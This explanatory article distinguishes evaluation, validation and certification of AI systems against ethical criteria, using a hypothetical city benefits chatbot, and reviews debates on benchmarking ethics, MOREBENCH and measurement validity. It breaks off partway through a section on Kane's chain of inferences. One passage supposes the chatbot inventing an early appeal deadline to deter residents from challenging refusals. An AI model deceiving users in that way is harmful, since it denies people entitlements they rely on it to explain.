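# Evaluating, validating and certifying AI systems against ethical criteria

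## What evaluating, validating and certifying each claim

An ethical criterion for an AI system is a stated standard for judging its conduct, such as treating applicants of different backgrounds alike or not deceiving its users. Companies, public authorities, researchers and outside auditors judge systems against such criteria. They publish the results as scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), as audit reports, and sometimes as certificates.

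Evaluation measures or judges how well a system meets a criterion under stated conditions. Validation gathers evidence that a measuring instrument's scores support the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that a defined object meets specified requirements. People easily confuse the three because, in everyday speech, calling a system "tested", "validated" or "certified" suggests that it is good. Specialists also disagree about how far a score can support a certificate. Some hold that no benchmark can capture ethics. Others want better instruments, certification against published criteria, or, instead of a certificate, a limited claim supported by a written argument.

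### One chatbot, three statements

Suppose a city runs a chatbot, built by a vendor, that advises residents on benefits, including who can claim housing support, which form to fill in, and what to do about a refusal. The city's criterion is that the chatbot should give equally good advice no matter who asks.

An evaluation team writes 1,000 test conversations in which someone asks a chatbot for help. For each set of circumstances, the team varies only the signs of who is asking, such as a name, a dialect or shaky English. The team also has the chatbot's advice to an enquirer in the same circumstances with none of these signs. A human or AI judge compares the two answers, marks a breach where the advice in the test conversation is worse, and finds 20 breaches.

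Evaluators can claim that the system broke the criterion in 20 of 1,000 test conversations. Someone who has validated the test can claim that its scores can be trusted for a particular purpose, such as choosing between two vendors or deciding whether to launch. A certifier, body X, can attest that version Y meets requirement Z until date D.

| | Evaluation | Validation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
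| Object | The chatbot, in one version and set-up | The instrument: test conversations, prompts, scoring rule and judge, for one purpose | The conformity of version Y to requirement Z |
| Who performs it | Anyone with access: vendor, city, researcher | The makers of the test and those who rely on its scores | A body independent of the vendor, with no interest as a user |
| Evidence it needs | Transcripts, marks, a record of the conditions | Match with residents' real enquiries, checks on the judge, a link between scores and conduct in use | Test results, audit findings and documents, set against Z |
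| How it can be wrong | Wrong version tested, wrong marks, wrong count | The test misses part of "equally good advice" or picks up something else | Version Y does not in fact meet Z |
| When it lapses | When the chatbot, its settings or the benefit rules change | When the test, its purpose or the people asking change | On date D, or earlier if X suspends or withdraws it |

### Evaluation

The count is accurate for those 1,000 conversations if the marking and bookkeeping are correct, but applying it to the city's residents requires much more. If the conversations were a random sample of residents' enquiries, the 95% confidence interval for the breach rate would be about 1.2% to 3.1%. Because a team invented the conversations, the real uncertainty is greater, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the count.

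The 2% figure doesn't establish a pass or fail either. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim asks whether a score of 90% is excellent or merely good, and answers that it depends. To turn a measurement into a yes-or-no decision, someone has to choose a pass mark, which further measurement cannot determine.

Evaluation is also broader than testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned an international standard on the subject. Its *Outline* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term for using a documented method to determine, in numbers or words, how far something meets documented criteria. Testing is one such method, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measurable characteristics. The 1,000 conversations are a test, while interviews with fifty residents about the advice they received would be another form of evaluation.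 NIST also warns that such methods may never fully address some heavily debated objectives, such as ethical behaviour. "Equally good advice whoever asks" is about as easy to evaluate as ethical criteria get, but the team still had to decide whether "worse" means only a missed entitlement or also a curt tone.

The evaluator's statement should include the test conditions, because they affect the result. Manheim lists the exact model version, the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) as sources of variation, and adds that language models can give different results even when evaluators control for these. Results also become outdated. If the city raises the income limit for housing support in April, the March scores apply only to advice about the old rules.

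### Validation

The fullest account of validation comes from psychology and education, where testers faced the problem long before AI. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American professional associations, defines validity in its opening chapter as how well theory and evidence back up what someone takes the scores to mean when using them for a stated purpose. Testers therefore validate an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, rather than the test itself, and the *Standards* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

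Suppose the judge is too harsh, but equally harsh on every vendor's chatbot. The scores may still rank two chatbots correctly, so the city can use them to choose a supplier. But the city can't use the same scores to establish whether fewer than 3% of residents' conversations will go wrong.

The procedure in *Validity* starts from the interpretation, spells out the propositions on which it depends, and then looks for evidence on each, paying attention to rival explanations of the scores. The 3% claim depends on at least four:

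- the test conversations resemble what residents actually ask;
- the names, dialects and other signs cover the groups the city has in mind;
- the judge responds to the quality of the advice and to nothing else;
- the chatbot behaves in service as it does in the test.

Each of these needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the others is. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations, it will report about 20 breaches in 1,000 conversations with a faultless chatbot. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only one real breach in four, 20 reported breaches mean about 80 real ones. The evaluators would report the same figure in both cases, and could tell them apart only by checking the judge against careful human marking.

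A test can fail to measure its construct, the abstract quality it is supposed to capture, in two ways. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the quality, as it would if every enquirer wrote in English in a city where many residents do not. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than that quality affects the scores, such as a judge's preference for long answers. Such mismatches are common in AI. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. They write that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid.

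Validation ends in a judgement about the weight of evidence, and the associations expect that the evidence needed may differ with the stakes. They also divide the work. The developer of a test owes evidence for the uses the developer intends, and anyone who puts the scores to a different use takes on the burden for that use. A city that takes a test built for comparing vendors and launches a chatbot on the strength of it has inherited the job of validation, whether or not anyone at the city has noticed. (Whether the scores serve to improve a system or to pass judgement on it is one such difference of use.)

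### Certification

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out the standard vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Anyone, including the maker, can carry this out, and it includes testing, inspection and audit as well as certification. Attestation means issuing a statement, following a decision, that the object has been shown to meet the requirements. Certification is "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", excluding accreditation, which has its own term.

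Body X issues a certificate only after it has selected material, tested or audited the chatbot, reviewed whether that work was adequate, and decided that the results show version Y meets requirement Z. The decision can depend on how Z is worded. If Z allows at most 25 breaches in the 1,000 test conversations, the chatbot passes with 20. If Z instead requires a breach rate of at most 2.5% among residents, the same 20 breaches do not demonstrate compliance, because the confidence interval reaches 3.1% even on the generous assumption that the conversations were drawn at random.

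Who makes the statement matters as much as its content. The vendor is the first party, and ISO/IEC call a vendor's own attestation a declaration. A consultant who audits the vendor's work on its behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. The city, as buyer and user, is the second party, and the vocabulary has no separate word for a second-party attestation. Only a body that is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the chatbot can certify it. An accreditation body attests that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing a particular kind of assessment, which is not evidence about any chatbot. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page, ISO writes standards for certifiers but leaves certification to external bodies.

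The object being certified also needs to be specified carefully. Under ISO/IEC's definition, it can be a product, process, data set, person or organisation. In *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a feasibility study for the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, Quiniou (2020) distinguishes three levels at which a system that learns from data could be certified: the learning model, the data and the results. A certificate for the vendor's training data would not show whether the chatbot gives good advice, and a resident who sees only a badge on the website cannot tell which of these X examined.

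A certificate has a fixed term, but the issuer can suspend or withdraw it sooner. Repeated checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, keep it valid during that term. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum of five years for certificates on AI systems under Annex I of the EU's AI Act and four years for those under Annex III, though its wording predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Certificates can be renewed after a fresh assessment. A vendor that ships a new version every month would go through 48 versions in four years. Either the certificate lapses at the first update or its scope has to cover changes the issuer has not seen. Quiniou concludes that systems which keep evolving need continuous monitoring. Even in force, a certificate conveys assurance but does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

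### Rival meanings of "validation" and "certified"

Engineers use "validation" for a check on the product, paired with verification. NIST, following the ISO 9000 standard on quality management, describes verification as checking that the product meets its specification, and validation as checking that it meets the requirements of its intended use. The vendor's specification might require the chatbot to answer in five languages, using the current table of benefit rates. If the chatbot does that, it passes verification. But if half the enquirers are asking on behalf of an elderly parent, and the chatbot always assumes that the enquirer is the claimant, it fails validation in the engineers' sense, even though it meets the specification, which omitted that need. An evaluator can verify the chatbot from the documents alone but has to know about its users to validate it in this sense.

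Conformity assessors also apply the terms "validation" and "verification" to claims. ISO/IEC defines validation as "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use or application" and verification as "confirmation of truthfulness", both by objective evidence. In practice, assessors validate claims about the future, such as a vendor's forecast that the chatbot will halve wrongly completed forms next year, and verify claims about the past, such as its statement that the chatbot handled 40,000 enquiries last year. The *ISO/IEC 17029* page from ANAB, an American accreditation body, describes both activities as confirming the reliability of information declared in claims. Because engineers use similar terms, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on the verification and validation of AI systems, includes a notice that ISO/IEC 17029 uses a similar phrase for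 a different audience and with a different scope.

In machine learning, "validation data" are examples that developers hold back from training and use to tune the system. The AI Act's definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers both evaluating the trained system and tuning its "non-learnable parameters", the settings that developers choose. A vendor who reports that the chatbot "performed well in validation" may mean only that it did well on these examples. Since the vendor picked the settings that did best on them, the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform on new ones.

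The terms have not settled. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026, lists the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among its points for public comment. The psychologists' sense of "validation" is the useful one for determining what a test score supports, because neither a product check nor a tuning run establishes that.

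"Certified" also has a mathematical meaning. Researchers call a classifier *f* certifiably robust at an input *x* when they have proved that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within a distance *r* of *x*. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. It involves no third party and holds for as long as the model stays the same. ISO/IEC list theorem proving and model checking among the methods for proving properties of AI systems. A property can be proved only if it can be stated formally. A vendor might prove that a small component that sorts enquiries by type of benefit ignores the enquirer's name, but no one has a formula for "equally good advice". NIST noted in 2025 that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable.

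### How the three acts come apart

None of the three statements follows from another. A sound test can yield a bad score. If the judge had marked 300 breaches instead of 20, that would not show a fault in the test, which may have done exactly what the city needed.

A chatbot can also score well because the test is flawed. For example, the evaluators might put the enquirer's name in a signature line, which the vendor's software strips before the text reaches the language model. If the questions differ only in the name, the model receives identical text and has nothing to discriminate on. The evaluators could then honestly report almost no breaches without having tested whether the model treats enquirers differently because of their names.

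A certifier can do its job correctly even when the requirement is poor. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general, and set no minimum standard for its quality. If Z requires only that the vendor keep a written equal-treatment policy and review it yearly, X can confirm that the vendor does this and issue a correct certificate for a chatbot that advises some residents badly.

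Numerical requirements have the same problem. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, argue that current fairness audits compare a system's outputs with mathematical definitions, neglect people who belong to several groups at once, and so do not necessarily result in a fair system. For example, the chatbot's test conversations might be divided equally among native-born men, native-born women, migrant men and migrant women, 250 each, with 10 of the 20 breaches affecting native-born men and the other 10 affecting migrant women. Men, women, migrants and the native-born would then each have a breach rate of 2%. The chatbot would exactly meet a requirement of equal rates by sex and by origin, but migrant women would get worse advice in 4% of their conversations and migrant men in none.

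## The view that ethics cannot be benchmarked

The city's criterion, that the chatbot give equally good advice to whoever asks, is narrow enough that two people can compare a pair of answers and mostly agree on which is worse. Whether the chatbot is ethical is a much broader question, and some critics think no benchmark could answer it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), a philosopher and an AI researcher, make the fullest case for this view in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. The journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in 2025.

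### The argument

A benchmark scores a system by comparing its output with the right answer. This works for ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, because each photograph has a right label, such as "zebra" for a picture of a zebra. Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but people can only call them wrong because right ones exist. To benchmark ethics in the same way, someone would have to supply the morally correct decision for every item.

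Researchers have often taken benchmark items from moral dilemmas. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would typically act in both cases. Followers of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person as a mere means. Most survey respondents would pull the switch but not push the person.

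LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas such as the trolley problem to test AI systems misunderstands their purpose. Philippa Foot invented the trolley problem in 1967 while writing about abortion, partly because people have fewer settled opinions about trolleys. Philosophers change one detail of a case until their intuitions shift, then ask why that detail matters. Their conclusion is conditional, stating what explains certain intuitions if someone has them. Dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. LaCroix allows that they could serve as a test only if someone established that a theory such as utilitarianism was correct, because the theory would then supply the answers.

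Avoiding dilemmas doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who marks an answer as morally correct assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, so LaCroix and Luccioni accuse benchmark builders of begging the question. They add that even if there are moral facts, a system in use will meet rare situations that nobody thought to test. Mishandling an unfamiliar situation is more serious for a self-driving car, which may kill someone, than for a chess program, which only loses a game.

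### The Moral Machine

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them whom it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scene had two possible outcomes, and the scenes varied in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

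Awad and colleagues set out to describe public expectations, and warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with that study, goes further and uses about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to automate the choice. It does so explicitly because nobody has a formal statement of the true ethical principles. The system fits a model of each voter's preferences and merges these into one model. When a car faces a dilemma with no technical or legal way out, the system picks the outcome that the voters would collectively choose. The paper also proves that, under two standard models of preference, all the common voting rules would accept the same option as a winner. This result settles how to count the votes, but it does not justify using them to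 decide who dies.

A benchmark built from survey responses would score a car by how often it agrees with the majority. LaCroix's *A Category Mistake* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, traces how this changes the question. Researchers want to know what is right in a given situation, but their data only show what most of the people who happened to answer the survey say they prefer.

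Even that answer depends on which options the survey offers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simpler versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women. Other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. A car that always spared women would match most answers to the first version and contradict nearly all answers to the second. Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the website that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not justify concluding that people want racist cars.

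Even near-unanimity does not always produce a verdict. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a decision. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is standing where it would swerve. A car that never swerves and a car that chooses at random both ignore sex, but the first kills the woman and the second gives each person an even chance. Participants in their study tended to favour inaction, but that preference is no more a moral fact than the others.

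The best defence of polling is an earlier suggestion, quoted by Noothigattu and colleagues, that a system built on many people's moral views might be morally better than any one of those people because their individual errors may cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting any distinction by age in such accidents. This clashes with the Moral Machine visitors' strong preference for the young, and polling more visitors wouldn't show which side is right.

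LaCroix goes too far in the other direction, arguing in a Blog of the APA post that survey answers and moral truth are "orthogonal", meaning unrelated, because they have no necessary connection. Two things can be correlated without a necessary connection, and popular opinion may well track moral truth to some degree. But checking this would require independent knowledge of the moral truth, which would make the survey unnecessary.

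### Does it matter what ethics is?

Whether there could be a correct answer key depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are.

Moral realists hold that a claim such as "murder is wrong" states a fact, regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a correct answer key exists in principle, and the problem is finding it. Against this position, LaCroix and Luccioni rely instead on the argument that no test set covers every rare situation. That argument is weaker than they suggest, because it applies to every test, including driving tests and medical exams.

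If the city's chatbot made no mistakes in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from residents' enquiries, the evaluators could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.3%. With 40,000 enquiries a year, that still allows up to about 120 mistakes. A kind of enquiry that comes up once in 100,000 would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the test, and it might be the kind where bad advice leads to someone losing their home. This is a good reason to limit the conclusions drawn from the score, but it doesn't mean that the score measures nothing.

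Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a framework, such as a society's conventions. LaCroix and Luccioni mention such views only in passing. If relativism is true, a benchmark can work well as long as its builder names the framework. A car that followed the German commission's rules would act rightly by that standard, and there would be no further moral fact for the test to miss. A relativist would reject only a score for being ethical independently of any framework.

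Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but always fail to, because there are no moral facts. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. On either view, there are no moral facts for an answer key to list, so ethics cannot be benchmarked against them. But even if error theory is true and no judge, nurse or benefits adviser has ever acted rightly, professional bodies can still examine them against a code of conduct.

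LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a label needn't refer to anything real, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses. They reply that the pictures of unicorns are real and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn, whereas data on moral conventions would only be a proxy for morality. This reply concedes a lot, because if agreement is enough to make data about unicorns accurate, a test builder can ask how much agreement there is on a particular moral question without first settling whether moral facts exist.

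Philosophers' disagreement about moral realism also doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible. It means only that a benchmark builder can't take realism for granted, which makes the builder's claim unwarranted. In the draft, LaCroix and Luccioni brought in metaethics "to show why it is impossible to benchmark ethical behaviour". The matching sentence in their 2025 article is more careful and refers only to claims about ethics that people often take for granted, though the abstract still uses the word "impossible". LaCroix agrees with the anti-realist reply that survey data are the closest anyone can get to measuring ethics, and objects only that researchers present the result as something more.

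### Hard cases and easy ones

A better objection to answer keys, which doesn't depend on metaethics, is that thoughtful people who know all the arguments still disagree about whether to push the man in the footbridge case. A test that marks "push" as wrong penalises utilitarians for their moral theory, and one that marks it as right penalises Kantians for theirs. More data about the case wouldn't help, because both sides already agree on what would happen.

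However, philosophers designed the footbridge case to make moral theories conflict. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves note that different theories often recommend the same act, though for different reasons. Suppose the city's chatbot invents an early appeal deadline so that fewer residents challenge a refusal. Utilitarians, Kantians and nearly everyone else would call that wrong. A test made up of such cases can have an answer key, as long as its builders check that people agree. They can't assume agreement, since even the ETHICS dataset, a well-known collection of everyday moral judgements, has labelling faults. Such a test is useful for catching systems that behave badly in obvious ways, but much less useful for ranking the systems that pass or predicting how they would handle a conflict of values.

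Evaluators can also test for consistency. The city's team does this with its paired answers, without having to decide how generous housing support ought to be. The team does rely on the widely shared moral premise that a name or a dialect shouldn't affect the quality of advice. A consistency test can show that something irrelevant influenced the advice, but a chatbot that advises everyone equally badly will pass, which is the same limit that Paulo and colleagues found in impartiality.

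### Scoring the reasoning

A third option is to grade how a system reasons and accept more than one conclusion. *MOREBENCH* (2025), by researchers from the University of Washington, Scale AI and other institutions, does this for 1,000 moral scenarios. In 58.6% of them an AI advises a person, and in the rest it has to act on its own. The team recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario and 23,018 in total. Each criterion is a single yes-or-no check, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another expert reviewed each scenario's criteria and was instructed to remove any that assumed a claim "that a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with".

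In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue. The climb could produce valuable medical data, but Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria. A response earns 3 points for weighing at least two competing values, 3 for explaining that turning back could lead to deaths by delaying a treatment for hypoxia (lack of oxygen), and 3 for reaching a clear conclusion, whatever it is. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, and 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct.

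A language model then judges whether each response meets each criterion. Scores run from 0, for a response that meets only the negative criteria, to 100, for one that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. The team checked the judge against human experts on 100 scenarios and found that it makes a fair number of errors. In its worst category, its F1 score, which accounts for both criteria it missed and criteria it wrongly marked as met, was 76.3 out of 100.

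To test whether the rubrics favour one conclusion, the team asked experts to write high-quality reasoning for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 30 dilemmas, a bias of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that a test can give similar marks to people who disagree, which answers much of the worry about reasonable disagreement.

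The rubrics still contain moral judgements, though smaller ones. Someone had to decide that leaving Alex behind is unacceptable and that a categorical answer is a serious fault. A strict Kantian might lose points for giving such an answer. About 72% of the experts came from the United States or Britain, and 74% were men, so a panel with a different makeup might have chosen other criteria or weights. Some criteria also have more ordinary problems. For example, the expedition rubric gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the scenario only calls Alex the most reliable.

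The team tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models' reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but 52.7% of those about identifying what is morally relevant. The individual models' results average 47.9% for "logical process", which covers how a model weighs considerations against each other, though the team gives 41.5% in the paper's text. Scores had little correlation with results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning or user preference (between −0.25 and 0.22). The team concludes that benchmarks in those areas can't predict moral reasoning, but 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

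Length is a bigger problem because a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families with several sizes, but it came first in four of them once the team corrected for length. Reasoning scores were also a weak guide to the quality of the final answer. Their correlation with answer scores was 0.21 before the correction and 0.47 after it, and neither was statistically significant. A certifier who cares about the advice residents receive would therefore have to grade the advice as well.

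A companion set of 150 scenarios avoids part of the dispute about standards by telling models which moral theory to apply. Experts wrote separate rubrics for five theories. Models did best with Kantian ethics (65.9% on average) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and worst with the contract theory of David Gauthier (56.7%). A grader can judge whether a model has applied a theory properly without knowing which theory is true, so LaCroix's exception for an established theory applies equally to one that the tester has specified.

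### Whose values, and what a certificate could state

LaCroix and Luccioni similarly propose that researchers ask how well a system matches stated values, and whose values those are, instead of whether it is ethical. They treat this as a problem of delegation, as when an employer relies on an employee. Delegation can fail because the system has a different objective from the people it acts for, because one side has information the other lacks, or because those people want different things from each other.

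The city council may think that equally good advice means the same answer to the same question. A migrants' association may think that a resident with limited English needs a longer answer and help with the form. Any test has to be based on some view of this, and the evaluators should report what that view is and who chose it. Otherwise the choice falls to whoever builds the test, often a company. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers in which 79% had authors with corporate ties.

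Replacing ethics with values raises problems, though. LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative", which a moral realist would dispute. More practically, a vendor could choose customer satisfaction as its value, measure it very well, and tell any critic that the chatbot meets it. Residents who complain about biased advice usually mean that the advice is wrong, whatever value the vendor has chosen. A useful standard therefore needs to give reasons for the value it names.

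The claim that ethics cannot be benchmarked holds for a single score meant to show that a system is ethical whatever one's moral views, and for answer keys to real dilemmas. Narrower criteria that people broadly agree on, or that someone has openly adopted, can be benchmarked. LaCroix and Luccioni allow for these when they write that researchers may not call a model ethical "unless they explicitly define what they mean".

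This matters for certification. If body X certifies that the chatbot "is ethical", it can't say which transcripts would count against that claim, and residents learn only that X approves. If X instead certifies that the chatbot states the correct appeal deadline in at least 99% of a defined set of conversations, anyone with the transcripts can check whether X was right, and printing "certified ethical" on the badge would add nothing to that finding.

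## The view that ethical conduct can be measured with a validated instrument

Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is, and some AI researchers want to measure ethical conduct in a similar way. They claim that once someone has stated a criterion, evaluators can build an instrument for it, collect evidence about what its scores mean, and work out which conclusions the scores support. They can hold this view while accepting that nobody has a list of correct answers to real dilemmas.

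This tradition keeps the psychologists' rule that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. The city can therefore only have a better or worse case for drawing a particular conclusion from its scores.

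Messick's earlier report, *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), separates the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures a quality from the ethical question of whether people should use it for a given purpose, which depends on the likely social consequences. Specialists still disagree about whether the word "validity" should cover both. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that it shouldn't, because the two concerns are incompatible and need different methods. Separating them has a practical advantage. If the council used a good chatbot score to justify closing its advice desk, people could accept that the score was accurate and still reject it as a defence of the closure.

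### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that someone has chosen and tied to things an observer can see. The third is the instrument, and the fourth is the scores it produces.

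For the city, the background concept is equal treatment, which might mean the same answer, effort, result or respect. The team could systematise it by calling advice worse, and the conversation a breach, if the advice leaves out an entitlement, gives a wrong deadline, names the wrong form or turns the enquirer away when the comparison answer did none of these. The instrument is the 1,000 conversations, the judge with its instructions and the rule for counting, and the score is 20.

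Writing down the second level makes it easier to tell whether a disagreement is about the definition or the instrument. A migrants' association that wants a curt tone to count is challenging the definition, while a housing officer who notices that the judge overlooks missing entitlements is challenging the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The choices about meaning then end up in code and marking guidelines, which are hard for the people affected to find.

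Some disputes that look statistical are about how to define fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

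A tool can't generally satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the defendants who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 defendants who won't reoffend in the first group, or 40%, but only 80 of 800 in the second, or 10%. Better data wouldn't show which standard is fair. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people should argue about this openly as a question of values.

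A poor instrument can also do harm when nobody disputes the definition. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little in benefits. The developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking that the measured income stayed the same. This would have tested the instrument's reliability, which is whether it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed.

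### Evidence about what a score means

Content evidence concerns what the test covers. The team can list the city's benefits and the common kinds of enquiry, then count how many test conversations deal with each. If a quarter of real enquiries are about appeals and the test includes only ten such conversations, the score is weak evidence of how well the chatbot handles appeals. Residents may notice gaps that specialists miss. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a measure of text that demeans social groups, disabled people might point out that the measure overlooks the habit of calling them "inspirational". The team also needs to check the scoring code, since a bug that dropped wrong deadlines from the total would make the chatbot look better than it is.

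To gather convergent evidence, the team compares its scores with another measure of the same thing. For example, two experienced welfare advisers could mark 200 of the paired answers. Agreement helps only if the second measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two crime-risk tools will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes, and both will miss the crimes that led to no arrest.

Human markers and an AI judge can also make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and scored the attraction between the daters. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had read negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. This is a single study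 about prediction, but it supports Pita's general point that agreement with human markers establishes reliability but not validity.

Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not track things it isn't meant to measure. To check whether the judge prefers long answers, the team can pad some answers with polite filler and see whether the marks change. More awkwardly, a score may track how large or capable a model is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that standard statistical methods for extracting separate capabilities from benchmark results often recover little more than model size. A city comparing two vendors on fairness would therefore want evidence that the scores reflect more than model size.

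Predictive evidence links the score to something outside the test. After six months, the city could check whether fewer residents win an appeal after following advice from the vendor with fewer test breaches. A poorly chosen outcome can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that picked patients by predicted cost, on the assumption that cost reflects need. But equally ill patients cost less if they have poor access to care, and in one such programme only 18% of those selected were Black. Complaints about the chatbot could mislead in the same way, because residents who struggle with English may be the least likely to complain.

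Consequential evidence covers what happens once people act on the scores. A vendor could bring its breaches close to zero by having its system answer every user with two vague sentences and a phone number. Wallach and colleagues give an example with better motives, in which a company uses a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text and may end up blocking members of the groups it demeans when they ask for help writing about their own lives.

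How much of this evidence the city needs depends on what it claims. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, by which they mean something directly measurable, from an abstract construct. If the city claims only that the chatbot rarely omits an entitlement in conversations like these, it needs good coverage and some evidence that the result holds in new settings. To claim that the chatbot is fair, it also has to show that the scores relate as they should to other measures and other qualities.

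That requires a theory of how fairness in a chatbot relates to everything else, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called a nomological network in 1955. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that nobody has explicitly worked one out for AI constructs. This is a serious gap in the measurement view, because nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.4 between fairness and helpfulness supports an instrument's validity without some idea of how strongly the two should correlate. For now, the view is much stronger for narrow claims than for claims about broad concepts like fairness.

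### Kane's chain

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, asked testers to write out and then examine every inference between the raw responses and the final decision. These inferences are, in order, scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring turns a transcript into a mark. It fails if the judge makes mistakes, the counting code has a bug, or the answer used for comparison is wrong.

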